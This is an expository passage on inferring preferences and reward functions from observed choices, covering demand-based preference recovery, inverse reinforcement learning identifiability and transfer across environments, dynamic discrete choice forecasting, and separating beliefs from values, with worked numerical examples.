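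A simple version of their example has two prizes and a subject who wants the best possible chance of the second. Utilities of 0.6 and 0.8 for the two prizes represent this preference. So do 0.7 and 0.714, or 0.707 and 0.7072, and an experimenter could continue the sequence with ever smaller gaps. Every pair would represent the subject's preference exactly, yet the utilities converge to about 0.7071 for both prizes, which represents indifference. The squares of the two utilities add up to 1 in every pair, apart from rounding, so fixing the scale that way doesn't prevent the problem.

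Fixing the utilities of two outcomes works better. For lotteries over money, Chambers and colleagues set the utility of the smallest payment to 0 and that of the largest to 1. They prove that, for many standard models of choice under uncertainty, the utilities then converge whenever the preferences do. If the subject maximises expected utility under uncertainty, the experimenter also recovers his beliefs about how likely each circumstance is. These results require the experimenter to know beforehand that the subject prefers more money to less.

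### Demand at every price

Economists more often observe purchases than choices from pairs. A demand function f(p, m) gives the bundle that a consumer buys at each list of prices p and income m. Nobody has such a complete record, but if even this did not determine her preferences, a finite set of receipts could not determine them either.

A consumer's choices at all possible prices usually determine her preferences. *The identification of preferences from equilibrium prices* (Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues, 1999) explains why this is so when her preferences are well-behaved. If she buys some of every good, the prices are proportional to the gradient of her utility function at the bundle she buys. With two goods, the ratio of the prices therefore gives the slope of her indifference curve there. If there are prices at which she would buy each bundle, the observer knows the slope at every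 bundle and can try to join the slopes into curves.

*Non-Smooth Integrability Theory* (Hosoya, 2022) gives a method for calculating a consumer's utility from her demand. The method starts with the prices and income at which she buys a bundle. It then moves the prices gradually to a reference level, adjusting her income so that she stays exactly as well off. For each small change in a good's price, her income must change by the price change times the quantity she buys of that good. Her income at the end serves as the utility of the original bundle.

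Suppose a consumer always spends half her income on each of two goods. At prices (4, 1) and an income of 8, she buys (1, 4). Let the first price p fall gradually from 4 to 1, while her income E adjusts to keep her equally well off. She buys E/(2p) of the first good, so dE/dp = E/(2p). Since E = 8 when p = 4, the solution is E = 4√p, which gives an income of 4 when p = 1. With 4 to spend at prices (1, 1), she buys (2, 2), so she likes (1, 4) and (2, 2) equally.

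This method gives a definite answer only if the equation for income has a single solution. Equations of this type can have several if the rate of change is too sensitive to the current value. For instance, a quantity that starts at 0 and grows at twice its own square root can stay at 0 for ever, or it can equal t² at time t. The *income-Lipschitz* condition prevents this. It requires that in any closed and bounded set of positive prices and incomes there is a constant L such that

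‖f(p, m₁) − f(p, m₂)‖ ≤ L|m₁ − m₂|.

In words, an extra dollar of income at fixed prices changes her purchases by no more than a fixed amount.

Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, proved the classic uniqueness result. As Kübler and colleagues summarise it, a demand function identifies the preference behind it if that preference is increasing and convex and satisfies a Lipschitz condition. Every preference that generates income-Lipschitz demand satisfies his condition, though some others satisfy it too. Mas-Colell also showed that uniqueness can fail without such restrictions, using an example by Lloyd Shapley in which two continuous preferences rank some bundles differently but produce the same continuous demand function. As Chambers and colleagues explain, the two preferences' indifference curves have the same slopes wherever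 the consumer buys.

Two consumers with Shapley's preferences would buy the same things at all prices and incomes, so observing more of their purchases would not tell them apart. Offering each of them a choice between two suitable bundles could reveal the difference, but ordinary purchases can't reproduce this test because a budget large enough for both bundles also allows many others. The preferences a record can identify therefore depend on the kinds of menu it contains as well as their number.

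*Recoverability revisited* (Hosoya, 2020) extends the uniqueness result by showing that if demand is income-Lipschitz and has a sufficiently wide range, exactly one upper semi-continuous preference corresponds to it. Upper semi-continuity is a weak form of continuity, under which a sequence of bundles all at least as good as x can't converge to one worse than x. The range is the set of bundles the consumer buys at some combination of prices and income. Hosoya gives examples where uniqueness or existence fails without these requirements.

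Mas-Colell showed in 1978 that preferences fitted to a finite record of purchases converge to the consumer's true preferences as the record grows richer, provided that demand is income-Lipschitz and meets a condition at the boundary. Kübler and colleagues showed that if a consumer's preferences are smooth and her observed purchases become dense in some region, finitely many of them are enough to predict, to any desired accuracy, what she will buy at any given prices that lead her to buy within that region.

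### Interpolation and extrapolation

The convergence theorems apply only within the tested region, so they justify *interpolation* but not *extrapolation*. Interpolation means predicting choices among options that lie between tested ones, and further tests can come as close to these options as the observer likes. Extrapolation means predicting choices that involve options outside the tested region. To extrapolate, the observer needs an assumption that connects the tested region to the options outside it.

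The unbounded agent always prefers larger numbers, while the peaked agent likes numbers less the further they are from 10. Suppose an observer offers both agents every pair from a dense set of numbers between 0 and 10. Both have continuous, locally strict preferences, so with a suitable closed class the theorem applies to the numbers from 0 to 10, and the observer learns that each agent prefers larger numbers in this range. The theorem doesn't apply to all the numbers from 0 upwards, because no test included a number above 10, so the observer can't predict either agent's choice from {8, 15}. Extending the tests to 20 would distinguish these two agents, but not the unbounded agent from one that peaks at 20.

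The two agents differ only in whether numbers keep getting better above 10. Assuming monotonicity means assuming that they do, which selects the unbounded agent, but no choice among numbers up to 10 can justify that assumption.

Monotonicity is more useful with two goods, where the observer can combine it with the subject's choices to rank bundles near the tested ones. It helps much less outside the tested region. If the observer has tested only bundles with at most 10 units of each good, monotonicity implies that (20, 20) ranks above (5, 5), but neither monotonicity nor the tests determine how (20, 1) ranks against (1, 20).

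Under other assumptions, an economist can use the record itself to predict choices far from those observed. A consumer has *homothetic* preferences if multiplying two bundles by the same factor never changes how she ranks them. Chambers and colleagues point out that a single indifference curve then determines the rest. The consumer in the earlier example spent 10 on (6, 2) at prices (1, 2) and 10 on (2, 6) at prices (2, 1). If her preferences are homothetic, (75, 25) and (25, 75) are best for her at the same prices when her income is 125. These are the purchases that the economist in the previous section had to estimate, and they again limit her to between 25 and 75 units of the first good when she has 100 to spend at prices (1, 1). This forecast depends on an assumption about rich consumers instead of observations of them. Her purchases could refute the assumption at incomes where she has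 been observed, for example if the share she spent on one good grew with her income, but they couldn't confirm it at higher incomes.

Expected utility works similarly. The utility of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so Chambers and colleagues can recover a preference over all lotteries from choices within a small region of them. Suppose the subject compares only lotteries that give each of three prizes a chance of between 30% and 40%. The observer can infer from enough such choices whether he would take one prize for certain over a gamble on the other two. The inference would fail for a subject who attaches special value to certainty, even if he behaved exactly like an expected-utility maximiser throughout the tested region. The choices also would not reveal how much he would like a fourth prize.

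Some assumptions are purely mathematical. Polemarchakis and Selden, in *Recoverability of risk and time preferences*, mention earlier work that recovered investors' utility functions from their demand for risky assets by assuming the functions were analytic from 0 upwards. The values of an analytic function on any interval, however short, determine it everywhere. In 1981, Dybvig and Polemarchakis avoided this assumption by adding a risk-free asset.

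Assuming that utility is analytic leaves the peaked agent's preference in the compatible set when the observer sees only choices between numbers. Those choices reveal only how the agent ranks the numbers. The peaked agent's utility function has a kink at 10 and so is not analytic, but −(x − 10)² is analytic and ranks all numbers the same way. Evidence about the sizes of the differences in utility, such as choices between gambles, could rule the preference out. If the observer knew that utility equalled x between 0 and 10, for example, analyticity would require it to equal x above 10 as well.

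A limit on how quickly utility can change lets an observer make predictions that weaken with distance. Suppose a number is worth 9 if the agent likes it as much as 9, and each unit above 10 can reduce a number's worth by at most 1. Then 11 is worth at least 9, and 15 is worth at least 5. The observer can predict that the agent will take 11 from {8, 11} and 15 from {3, 15}, but can't predict its choice from {8, 15}. The peaked agent is the worst case that this limit allows. If each unit could reduce a number's worth by 2, the observer could no longer make either prediction. The observer can't tell which limit is right from choices between numbers up to 10.

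## Does a reward inferred in one environment hold in another?

In the choices examined so far, people got what they picked. When an agent acts over time, what it gets also depends on how its environment responds, so inverse reinforcement learning has to infer the reward from both the agent's policy and the environment's dynamics. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), for an agent that always acts optimally and whose reward depends only on the state. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Ng and Russell first described all the rewards that fit the policy and then picked the one that separates it most sharply from other policies. They needed a rule for choosing because many rewards always fit, including one that is the same in every state.

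An observer who only wanted to reproduce the behaviour could copy the policy. But a record of a driver's turns in one city is no use in another, while a reward for arriving quickly and safely might still apply. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people adapt their decisions to the regulations they face. A pattern estimated under one set of regulations may therefore disappear under the next, so a forecaster needs to know what people are trying to achieve.

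### Two changes that behaviour does not reveal

A reward function can change in two ways without any effect on behaviour. One is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Each state s has a number Φ(s), its potential, and the new reward is

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the discount rate γ is 0.9, and one state has a potential Φ of 200 while all others have 0. Entering that state then adds 180 to the reward, and leaving at the next step subtracts 200. These cancel because a loss of 200 at the next step is equivalent to a loss of 180 now. If the agent stays, each step there subtracts 20, and these losses, together with the 200 if it eventually leaves, also have a discounted total of 180. Over any sequence of states, the extra terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence.

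The other change, which Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same:

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)].

Here E is the average over the next state S′, weighted by each state's probability under the dynamics. The reward for a next state that never occurs can take any value.

For example, suppose an agent chooses once between an action with reward 0 and a gamble. The gamble leads to one of two states with equal probability and gives a reward of 1 in both. Redistribution can change these rewards to 1 + K and 1 − K, for any K. The mean is still 1, so the agent still prefers the gamble, and an agent that sometimes makes mistakes would make them equally often with either set of rewards.

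Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that these are the only changes to the reward that behaviour can't reveal for two common models of an imperfect agent, the Boltzmann-rational planner and the *entropy-regularised* agent. The entropy-regularised agent maximises its return plus a bonus for spreading its choices over several actions. Behaviour reveals less about the reward of an agent that always acts optimally, because its choices don't show how it ranks the actions it never takes.

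This ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, because all the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised agent rank all policies in the same order there. An observer can therefore use any of them to train another agent for the same task.

### When the dynamics change slightly

If the probability of the gamble's second state rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the mean payment becomes 0.49(1 + K) + 0.51(1 − K) = 1 − 0.02K.

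| K | Mean when the probability is 0.5 | Mean when it is 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | −1 |

If K is 100, the change of one percentage point makes the gamble worse than the alternative, and the choice reverses. An observer who had inferred that the gamble pays 1 in both states would predict the wrong choice.

The same problem arises with a smaller change. If the probability rises by δ, the mean becomes 1 − 2δK, which is negative whenever K is greater than 1/(2δ). Even if δ is one in a million, the choice reverses for every K above 500,000. The compatible set contains a reward for each value of K, so some of its rewards lead to the opposite choice however similar the two environments are.

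Skalse and Abate show how general this problem is in Theorems 52 to 55. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards order all policies in the same way, to 1. This distance limits how much an agent could lose by pursuing one reward when the other is the right one. Suppose the observer knows the whole policy in one environment and uses any of the three models of the agent described above. If the dynamics differ in the second environment, even in a single state, some rewards that fit the policy have different optimal policies there. Whatever the policy, the greatest distance between rewards that fit it is 1 in the second environment.

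The same two results hold if the dynamics stay the same but the discount rate changes, provided that the agent's actions affect where it goes next in at least one state. For example, suppose the agent can either finish its task at once for a reward of 1 or first pass through the state with the loan, with no other reward on the way. At a discount rate of 0.9, the detour is worth 0, so the agent finishes at once. At 0.89, it values the repayment of 200 at only 178, so the detour is worth 2 and the agent takes it. Without the loan, it would finish at once at both rates.

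Skalse and Abate illustrate a change in dynamics with a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot tries to move right, it is equally likely to land directly right, up and right, or down and right, and the other directions work similarly. Its behaviour shows that trying to move right is worth 1 on average and trying to move left is worth −1. One reward that fits gives 3 for landing directly right and 0 for landing on either diagonal. Another gives −3 for landing directly right and 3 for landing on either diagonal. If each reward gives the opposite values for the matching squares on the left, both fit everything the robot does. Once the floor is dry, the robot always lands where it intends, so it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

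Large stakes can stay hidden in ordinary behaviour as well as in examples that may look contrived, like the payments that cancel. If two roads carry the same risk of a crash, we can't tell from a driver's choice between them how much she dreads crashing. If roadworks then make one road slightly more dangerous, her choice may depend on that dread.

### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues show that behaviour in two environments can reveal much more. Their agents are entropy-regularised, so the odds of choosing one action over another reveal how much more it is worth. They let the reward f(s, a) depend on the state and the action but not on the next state. If the agent follows a policy π in one environment, the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

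f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)],

where λ is the weight on the bonus for spreading choices, and v is any function of the state. Whichever v the observer picks turns out to be the total value that an agent with that reward expects from each state onwards. With 10 states and 4 actions, for instance, there are 40 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The 10 values of v account for the rest.

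The observer can't tell how much of an action's value to the agent is immediate and how much lies in what the agent expects later. A driver who always takes the coast road may enjoy the road, or she may like the town it leads to. If the road is extended to bypass that town and lead to another, her next choice helps show which she values. In the formula, the terms in v are potential shaping averaged over next states, and the average depends on the dynamics. A different set of rewards therefore fits the behaviour under different dynamics, and only rewards in both sets fit the behaviour in both environments.

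Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents share a reward but face suitably different dynamics or discount rates, their policies identify the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to check. With n states, each environment has n unknown state values, making 2n in total. Comparing the two policies gives linear equations for these unknowns. The policies identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the equations have rank 2n − 1, so that the only remaining degree of freedom is the constant.

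One environment can be enough to identify the reward if the task has a deadline. Cao and colleagues consider an agent whose reward stays the same over time and whose final payoff the observer knows. As the deadline approaches, the agent has fewer future steps to consider, so changes in its behaviour help the observer separate immediate from future rewards. If the agent's actions can take it through a varied enough set of states before the deadline, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant.

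In other cases, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an *exogenous* variable, which is one the agent can't affect, such as the weather. If nothing a farmer does affects whether it rains, her behaviour may show how she farms in the rain but not whether she likes it. An observer who only wants to predict how she farms doesn't need to know whether she likes rain, unless she gains a way to make it. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward that fits two agents leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment, even if the agents' policies don't identify the reward.

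### How different the environments must be

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how it can mislead an observer who has only a finite number of demonstrations. Their example has two states and two actions, and the expert wants to be in state 1. In the first environment, the actions have no effect on where the expert goes. In the second, they change the probability of the next state by a small amount β, but only in one of the states. Any β above 0 satisfies the rank condition, so an observer who knew both policies perfectly could identify the reward up to a constant.

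But if β is tiny, the expert's behaviour is also nearly optimal for the opposite reward, which favours state 0, and ordinary sampling error could lead an observer to infer that reward. In a third environment, where an agent in state 1 can choose whether to stay there, an agent trained on the inferred reward would tend to leave. Measured by the expert's reward, it would do about 4.81 worse than the best policy, on a scale where spending every step in state 1 is worth 10.

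Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much two environments differ. For each environment, the changes in reward that behaviour doesn't reveal form a subspace, like a line or a plane, in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. *Principal angles* describe how two such subspaces are oriented relative to each other. The smallest angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the change that adds a constant to every reward. The second smallest is zero if they share any other direction. If it is small but positive, some change in reward is hard to detect from behaviour in either environment, and a small error in measuring the policies can become a large error in the inferred reward.

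They prove that a reward inferred from two environments will work in every environment with the same states and actions, with a loss of at most

ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)].

Here θ is the second smallest angle, and ε̂ measures how far the experts' behaviour is from optimal under the inferred reward. The constants η and σ depend on the task and on the agent's regularisation. For small angles, halving θ multiplies the bound by about four. The bound can be very loose even when θ is large, because with the usual entropy bonus σ may shrink exponentially as the agent looks further ahead. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't estimate how many demonstrations a typical task needs.

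In an experiment on a simulated grid, an observer inferred a reward from two experts, one pushed north by the wind and the other pushed east. The experiment varied the strength of the wind and gave the observer between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each expert. Stronger wind made the two environments more different, and the inferred reward then worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid with rearranged controls.

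### Why the two sets of results differ

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a result that seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. A reward inferred from one expert in a single environment gives nearly optimal behaviour in any environment with sufficiently similar dynamics, apart from a loss due to imperfect demonstrations. The two papers make different assumptions about rewards and agents and measure errors differently.

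Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards. In the gamble, suppose the observer knows that every payment lies between −10 and 10. Then K is at most 9, and at a probability of 0.51 the mean is at least 0.82, so the observer can safely predict that the agent will still prefer the gamble. This limit is as hard to justify from the record as the previous section's limit on how quickly utility can change. In their theorem, the part of the possible loss that comes from the change in dynamics grows with the square of the range of rewards. That part could be large for the driver who dreads crashing, whose rewards might span a very wide range.

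A limit on rewards would not be enough if the agent always chose optimally. Choosing the gamble would show only that its mean is above 0. The mean could be 0.1, with payments of 10 and −9.8, and raising the probability of the loss to 0.51 would then make it about −0.1. If the agent were entropy-regularised, an observer could infer that the mean is 1 from how often it chose the gamble. The positive results therefore depend on the agent's mistakes having a known pattern. If the observer has the wrong model of how the agent chooses, the inferred reward sizes may be wrong.

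The form of the reward matters mainly when learning from several environments. Cao, Rolland, Schlaginhaufen and their colleagues all attach rewards to states and actions, whereas Skalse and Abate also let them depend on the next state. Within a single environment this adds nothing, because an observer can replace the rewards for the different next states with their average. For example, if a gamble gives a reward of 1 + K or 1 − K with equal probability, the average is 1. When the probabilities change, that average changes too, but a reward of 1 attached to the gamble itself would stay the same.

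Rewards that depend on the next state have many more unknowns, so two environments are usually too few to determine them. Two are enough for the gamble, where observations at 0.5 and 0.51 give two equations for the two payments, but a gamble with ten possible outcomes would need ten suitably different sets of probabilities. Even then, an observer couldn't rule out potential shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged under all dynamics as long as the discount rate stays the same. An observer who varies only the dynamics therefore can't identify a reward that depends on the next state up to a constant, but doesn't need to in order to predict behaviour at the same discount rate.

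Even when rewards are attached to states and actions, observing one environment may not be enough to infer a reward that holds in another. The large rewards could come one step later, for whatever the agent does in the two states that the gamble leads to. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, a reward inferred from one expert is not guaranteed to transfer exactly, even to similar dynamics, unless the observer restricts the class of rewards further. Their own guarantee allows some loss, which they measure in units of the expert's reward, whereas Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the size of rewards. Two rewards can therefore be at distance 1 even when the agent has little reward to gain or lose.

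A reward is easier to identify when the observer can assume it belongs to a narrower class. Rolland and colleagues consider rewards that are weighted sums of a few known features, such as travel time and fuel, so the observer has to find only the weights. A reward that depends only on the state can sometimes be recovered from a single environment. Like homotheticity in the shopper example, such an assumption makes a definite forecast possible, but the forecast is wrong if the agent also cares about something the assumed form leaves out.

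### Choosing environments and choosing a reward

Some environments are more informative than others, which matters if the observer can choose where to watch the agent. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method for choosing among a fixed collection of environments. The observer first requests demonstrations in each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. The observer then requests them wherever they would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour in the collection. After the initial phase, the guaranteed loss in the collection shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments.

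For environments outside the collection, the guarantee includes an extra term that more demonstrations don't reduce. This term reflects aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the available ones. The observer can remove it only by adding a suitable environment to the collection.

In one test, a simulated expert moved through mazes with three goals of different value. A version of the method without the initial phase needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of 100 demonstrations from mazes taken in rotation. This version often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it was indifferent between all the squares it could reach.

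Villin and colleagues also trained several methods on 100 demonstrations from small random environments and tested them on 1,000 new ones. The table gives each method's loss in the worst of the new environments, multiplied by 100. In the first column, the ten training environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the second, some were very similar and others were unlike the rest.

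| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward inferred from all ten in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from actively chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward inferred from one environment did worse than a copy of the policy, although people usually infer a reward because they expect it to transfer better. In the evenly varied set, most of the improvement came from using several environments instead of one. Actively choosing environments mattered more in the uneven set, where rotating through them used many demonstrations on environments that provided much the same information. The experts in these tests were simulations that followed the assumed model exactly, so the results don't show how the methods would perform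 with people.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study how a teacher who knows the reward can teach it to a machine. The teacher can give demonstrations, compare two courses of events, correct the machine or stop it. Demonstrations narrowed the set of possible rewards most when the teacher gave only five pieces of feedback, because each one implies that the demonstrated course is better than many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it most. In the gamble, for example, comparing the two outcomes directly would show which has the higher reward, which the agent's choice of the gamble can't do. Yet they find that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward. Their method therefore first selects informative environments, then looks for feedback within them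 that takes little effort. On new environments, it did better than spreading the same amount of feedback evenly.

When no further environments are available, the observer can still pick one reward from the compatible set. Ng and Russell's rule does this, as do the popular maximum-entropy methods. Cao and colleagues point out that some maximum-entropy methods tacitly treat the agent as caring only about immediate rewards, and Rolland and colleagues note that none of these rules guarantees finding the true reward. Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli have recently proposed choosing a reward that is robust to the ambiguity, and one of their papers uses the average (centroid) of a set of rewards. For the gamble, averaging over all K from −100 to 100 gives K = 0, which predicts that the agent will still prefer the gamble at 0.51. This is a reasonable guess if positive and negative values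 of K are equally plausible, but the observed choices don't support that assumption. A range from 0 to 200 would give K = 100 and the opposite prediction.

### Predicting choices without knowing the payoffs

Economists met the same problem in *dynamic discrete choice*, which models people or firms that repeatedly choose among a few options, taking future payoffs into account. Each option's payoff includes a random part that the economist doesn't observe, so choices look partly random, as they do for an entropy-regularised agent. John Rust (1994) and later Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) showed that choices alone don't determine the payoffs in these models, even if the economist knows the discount rate and the distribution of the random part. A common solution is to assume a value for one option's payoff, such as zero.

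Some forecasts can still be right even if the assumption is wrong. Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues showed that some counterfactual behaviour is identified even when the payoffs are not. For example, suppose two firms are each deciding whether to enter a market, and both have a discount rate of 0.9. Their payoffs, leaving out the random part, are as follows.

| | First firm | Second firm |
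|---|---|---|
| Cost of entering | 100 | 55 |
| Profit in each later year | 10 | 5 |
| Cost of closing | 0 | 50 |
| Value of entering and staying | −10 | −10 |
| Value with an entry subsidy of 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Value if entry costs fall by 15% | 5 | −1.75 |

The second firm's payoffs are the first firm's after potential shaping, with a potential of 50 on being in the market, so the two firms behave identically. At present both stay out. A subsidy of 20 adds 20 to each firm's payoff from entering. The two sets of payoffs still differ only by potential shaping, so both firms enter, and the economist can forecast this without knowing which firm is which. A 15% cut in entry costs is worth 15 to the first firm but only 8.25 to the second, so only the first enters.

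In Skalse and colleagues' terms, all the rewards that fit the record imply the same effect for the subsidy, but not for the percentage cut. More generally, the economist can forecast the effect of adding known amounts to the payoffs if the dynamics and the discount rate stay the same. The effect of a change in the dynamics is harder to forecast. If established firms began to fail at random, without having to pay to close, the second firm would sometimes avoid its closing cost of 50, but the first has no closing cost, so it would save nothing.

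## Can values be told apart from beliefs and mistakes?

The results on inferring rewards depended on the assumptions that the agent knew the dynamics of its environment and that the observer knew how the agent chose. An economist who forecasts that a subsidy will bring firms into a market similarly assumes that the firms understand the subsidy and respond to it sensibly. Without such assumptions, a surprising choice has several possible explanations. Someone who takes the slow road home may like the view, may wrongly believe the fast road is closed, or may have missed the turning.

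### Known values, unknown beliefs

Bellot and colleagues study an observer who knows what an agent values but not everything it believes. The agent maximises expected utility and is grounded in its training environment, so its beliefs about its decisions there are correct. Even so, the observer may be unable to determine what the agent would choose in a new environment.

The example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, labelled 0 and 1. The outcome is worth 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in ways nobody records, such as fitness.

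| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | no | yes |
| 2 | unhealthy | no | yes |
| 3 | unhealthy | yes | no |
| 4 | healthy | yes | yes |
| 5 | unhealthy | no | no |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the system prefers treatment 1. The system then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. This changes nothing for types 1 and 4. But the other three types have only had unhealthy blood pressure, so the training environment doesn't show how they would respond with healthy blood pressure. The system's world model may fill this gap in different ways.

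| | Recover with treatment 0 | Recover with treatment 1 | System chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world model | 20% (type 4) | 80% (all but type 2) | 1 |
| Second world model | 80% (all but type 1) | 40% (types 1 and 4) | 0 |

Both world models agree with everything that happened in training, so the observer can't tell which one the system has.

Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap between two decisions as the difference in their expected utilities according to the agent's world model. The observer can calculate the lowest this gap could be. Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients. Treatment 1 works for both types and treatment 0 only for type 4, so these patients add 0.4 to the expected utility of treatment 1 and 0.2 to that of treatment 0. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for the other 60% while treatment 0 works for all of them, and the gap is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In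 the worst case for treatment 0, the gap in its favour is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. With no data, both figures would be −1, so the observer has learned something. But the observer can rule out a treatment only if the lowest possible gap in favour of the other is above 0, so neither treatment can be ruled out here.

Their Theorem 1 generalises this calculation to any intervention that sets certain variables to known values. Wherever the variables did not already have those values, the observer assumes the worst about one decision and the best about another. If the first decision still has the higher expected utility, the agent will not take the second. If no pair of decisions passes this test, every decision is the best one under some world model that fits the data, so even a better analysis of the same data couldn't rule any of them out.

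The result depends heavily on how common the new conditions were in training. Suppose the recovery rates among patients with healthy blood pressure stay the same, at 100% with treatment 1 and 50% with treatment 0, but these patients make up a share q of all patients in training. When everyone has healthy blood pressure, treatment 1 works for at least q of all patients, and treatment 0 for at most 0.5q + (1 − q). The observer can therefore rule out treatment 0 if q is more than two-thirds.

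Theorem 2 extends the test to an agent that is grounded in several environments, each of which fixes some of the variables that the new environment will fix. The observer can take the lower limit for one decision and the upper limit for the other from different environments. Suppose a new clinic will control both blood pressure and diet. If only 20% of patients in ordinary practice already have the combination the clinic will set, the observer knows nothing about the other 80%. But if 90% of the patients in a trial that controlled blood pressure had the diet the clinic will set, the unknown share falls to 10%.

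Both theorems require the observer to know what the intervention does. Theorem 3 covers an agent that learns only that something has changed in how certain variables arise. The agent might then believe that the change makes the first treatment useless and the second certain to work, or the reverse. The lowest possible gap is −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever happened in training, so the observer can't rule out any decision.

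Some information about the change can help. If the observer and the system both know that 90% of the new patients have the same blood pressure as types 1 and 4, the limits for those patients are about −0.55 and −1. The formula gives only a safe limit, so the system may be more predictable than these figures indicate.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions about the agent. When they allow its beliefs about the training environment to be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, their estimates of the limits fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. The agent may also have learned to value a proxy, such as its own idea of the patient's progress, instead of recovery. If the proxy is satisfied in at least 90% of recoveries, the limits are −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing connects the proxy to recovery, both limits return to −1.

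Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, even when its choices are predictable. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the person would have done equally well under the same decision had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can never conclude from behaviour that the agent believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair. Both beliefs are about what would have happened to a particular person, and the agent's decisions don't depend on them.

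### Trading probability against value

In the medical example, the observer can see whether patients recover and knows that the system values recovery. Decision theorists have studied a harder case, in which the observer must infer both probabilities and utilities from choices. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that someone whose choices among bets satisfy certain axioms behaves as if she assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every prize. These probabilities are unique only if the utility of a prize doesn't depend on which event occurs.

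That assumption is often doubtful. Suppose a man is equally happy with a ticket that pays $1 if he falls ill next year and one that pays $1 if he stays well. He may think the two events are equally likely. Or he may think he has a 20% chance of falling ill but value money four times as much when he is ill, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. In general, dividing the probability of an event by some number and multiplying all utilities in that event by the same number leaves every comparison between bets unchanged. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 makes no difference.

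Showing the man new evidence doesn't help tell the two explanations apart. If a medical test doubles the odds that he will fall ill, both predict that he will give up two of the tickets that pay if he stays well for one that pays if he falls ill. In the first, the odds of illness rise from 1:1 to 2:1. In the second, they rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and money is still worth four times as much to him when he is ill.

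In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that even if an observer assumes that prizes have constant value, the probabilities inferred from someone's bets depend on which prizes the observer treats as constant. They illustrated this with currencies. For example, suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen, and a trader is indifferent between a bet that pays $1 in the first case and one that pays $1 in the second. Two descriptions fit all her bets. If dollars have the same value to her in both cases, she considers the two exchange rates equally likely. If yen do, she is indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 150 in the second, so she must give the first a probability of 60%.

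Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983 to supplement actual choices with hypothetical ones in which the person takes the probabilities as given. We could ask the man how he would trade his tickets if he knew that his chance of illness was 50%. If he values money four times as much when ill, he should give up four tickets that pay if he stays well for one that pays if he falls ill. This separates the two explanations, but it relies on his answers about a situation he isn't in.

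Different beliefs can even lead people with opposite values to act the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is sensible under either one, given the matching belief. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help show which she wants, if we can assume that she still acts sensibly and wants the same thing.

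### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

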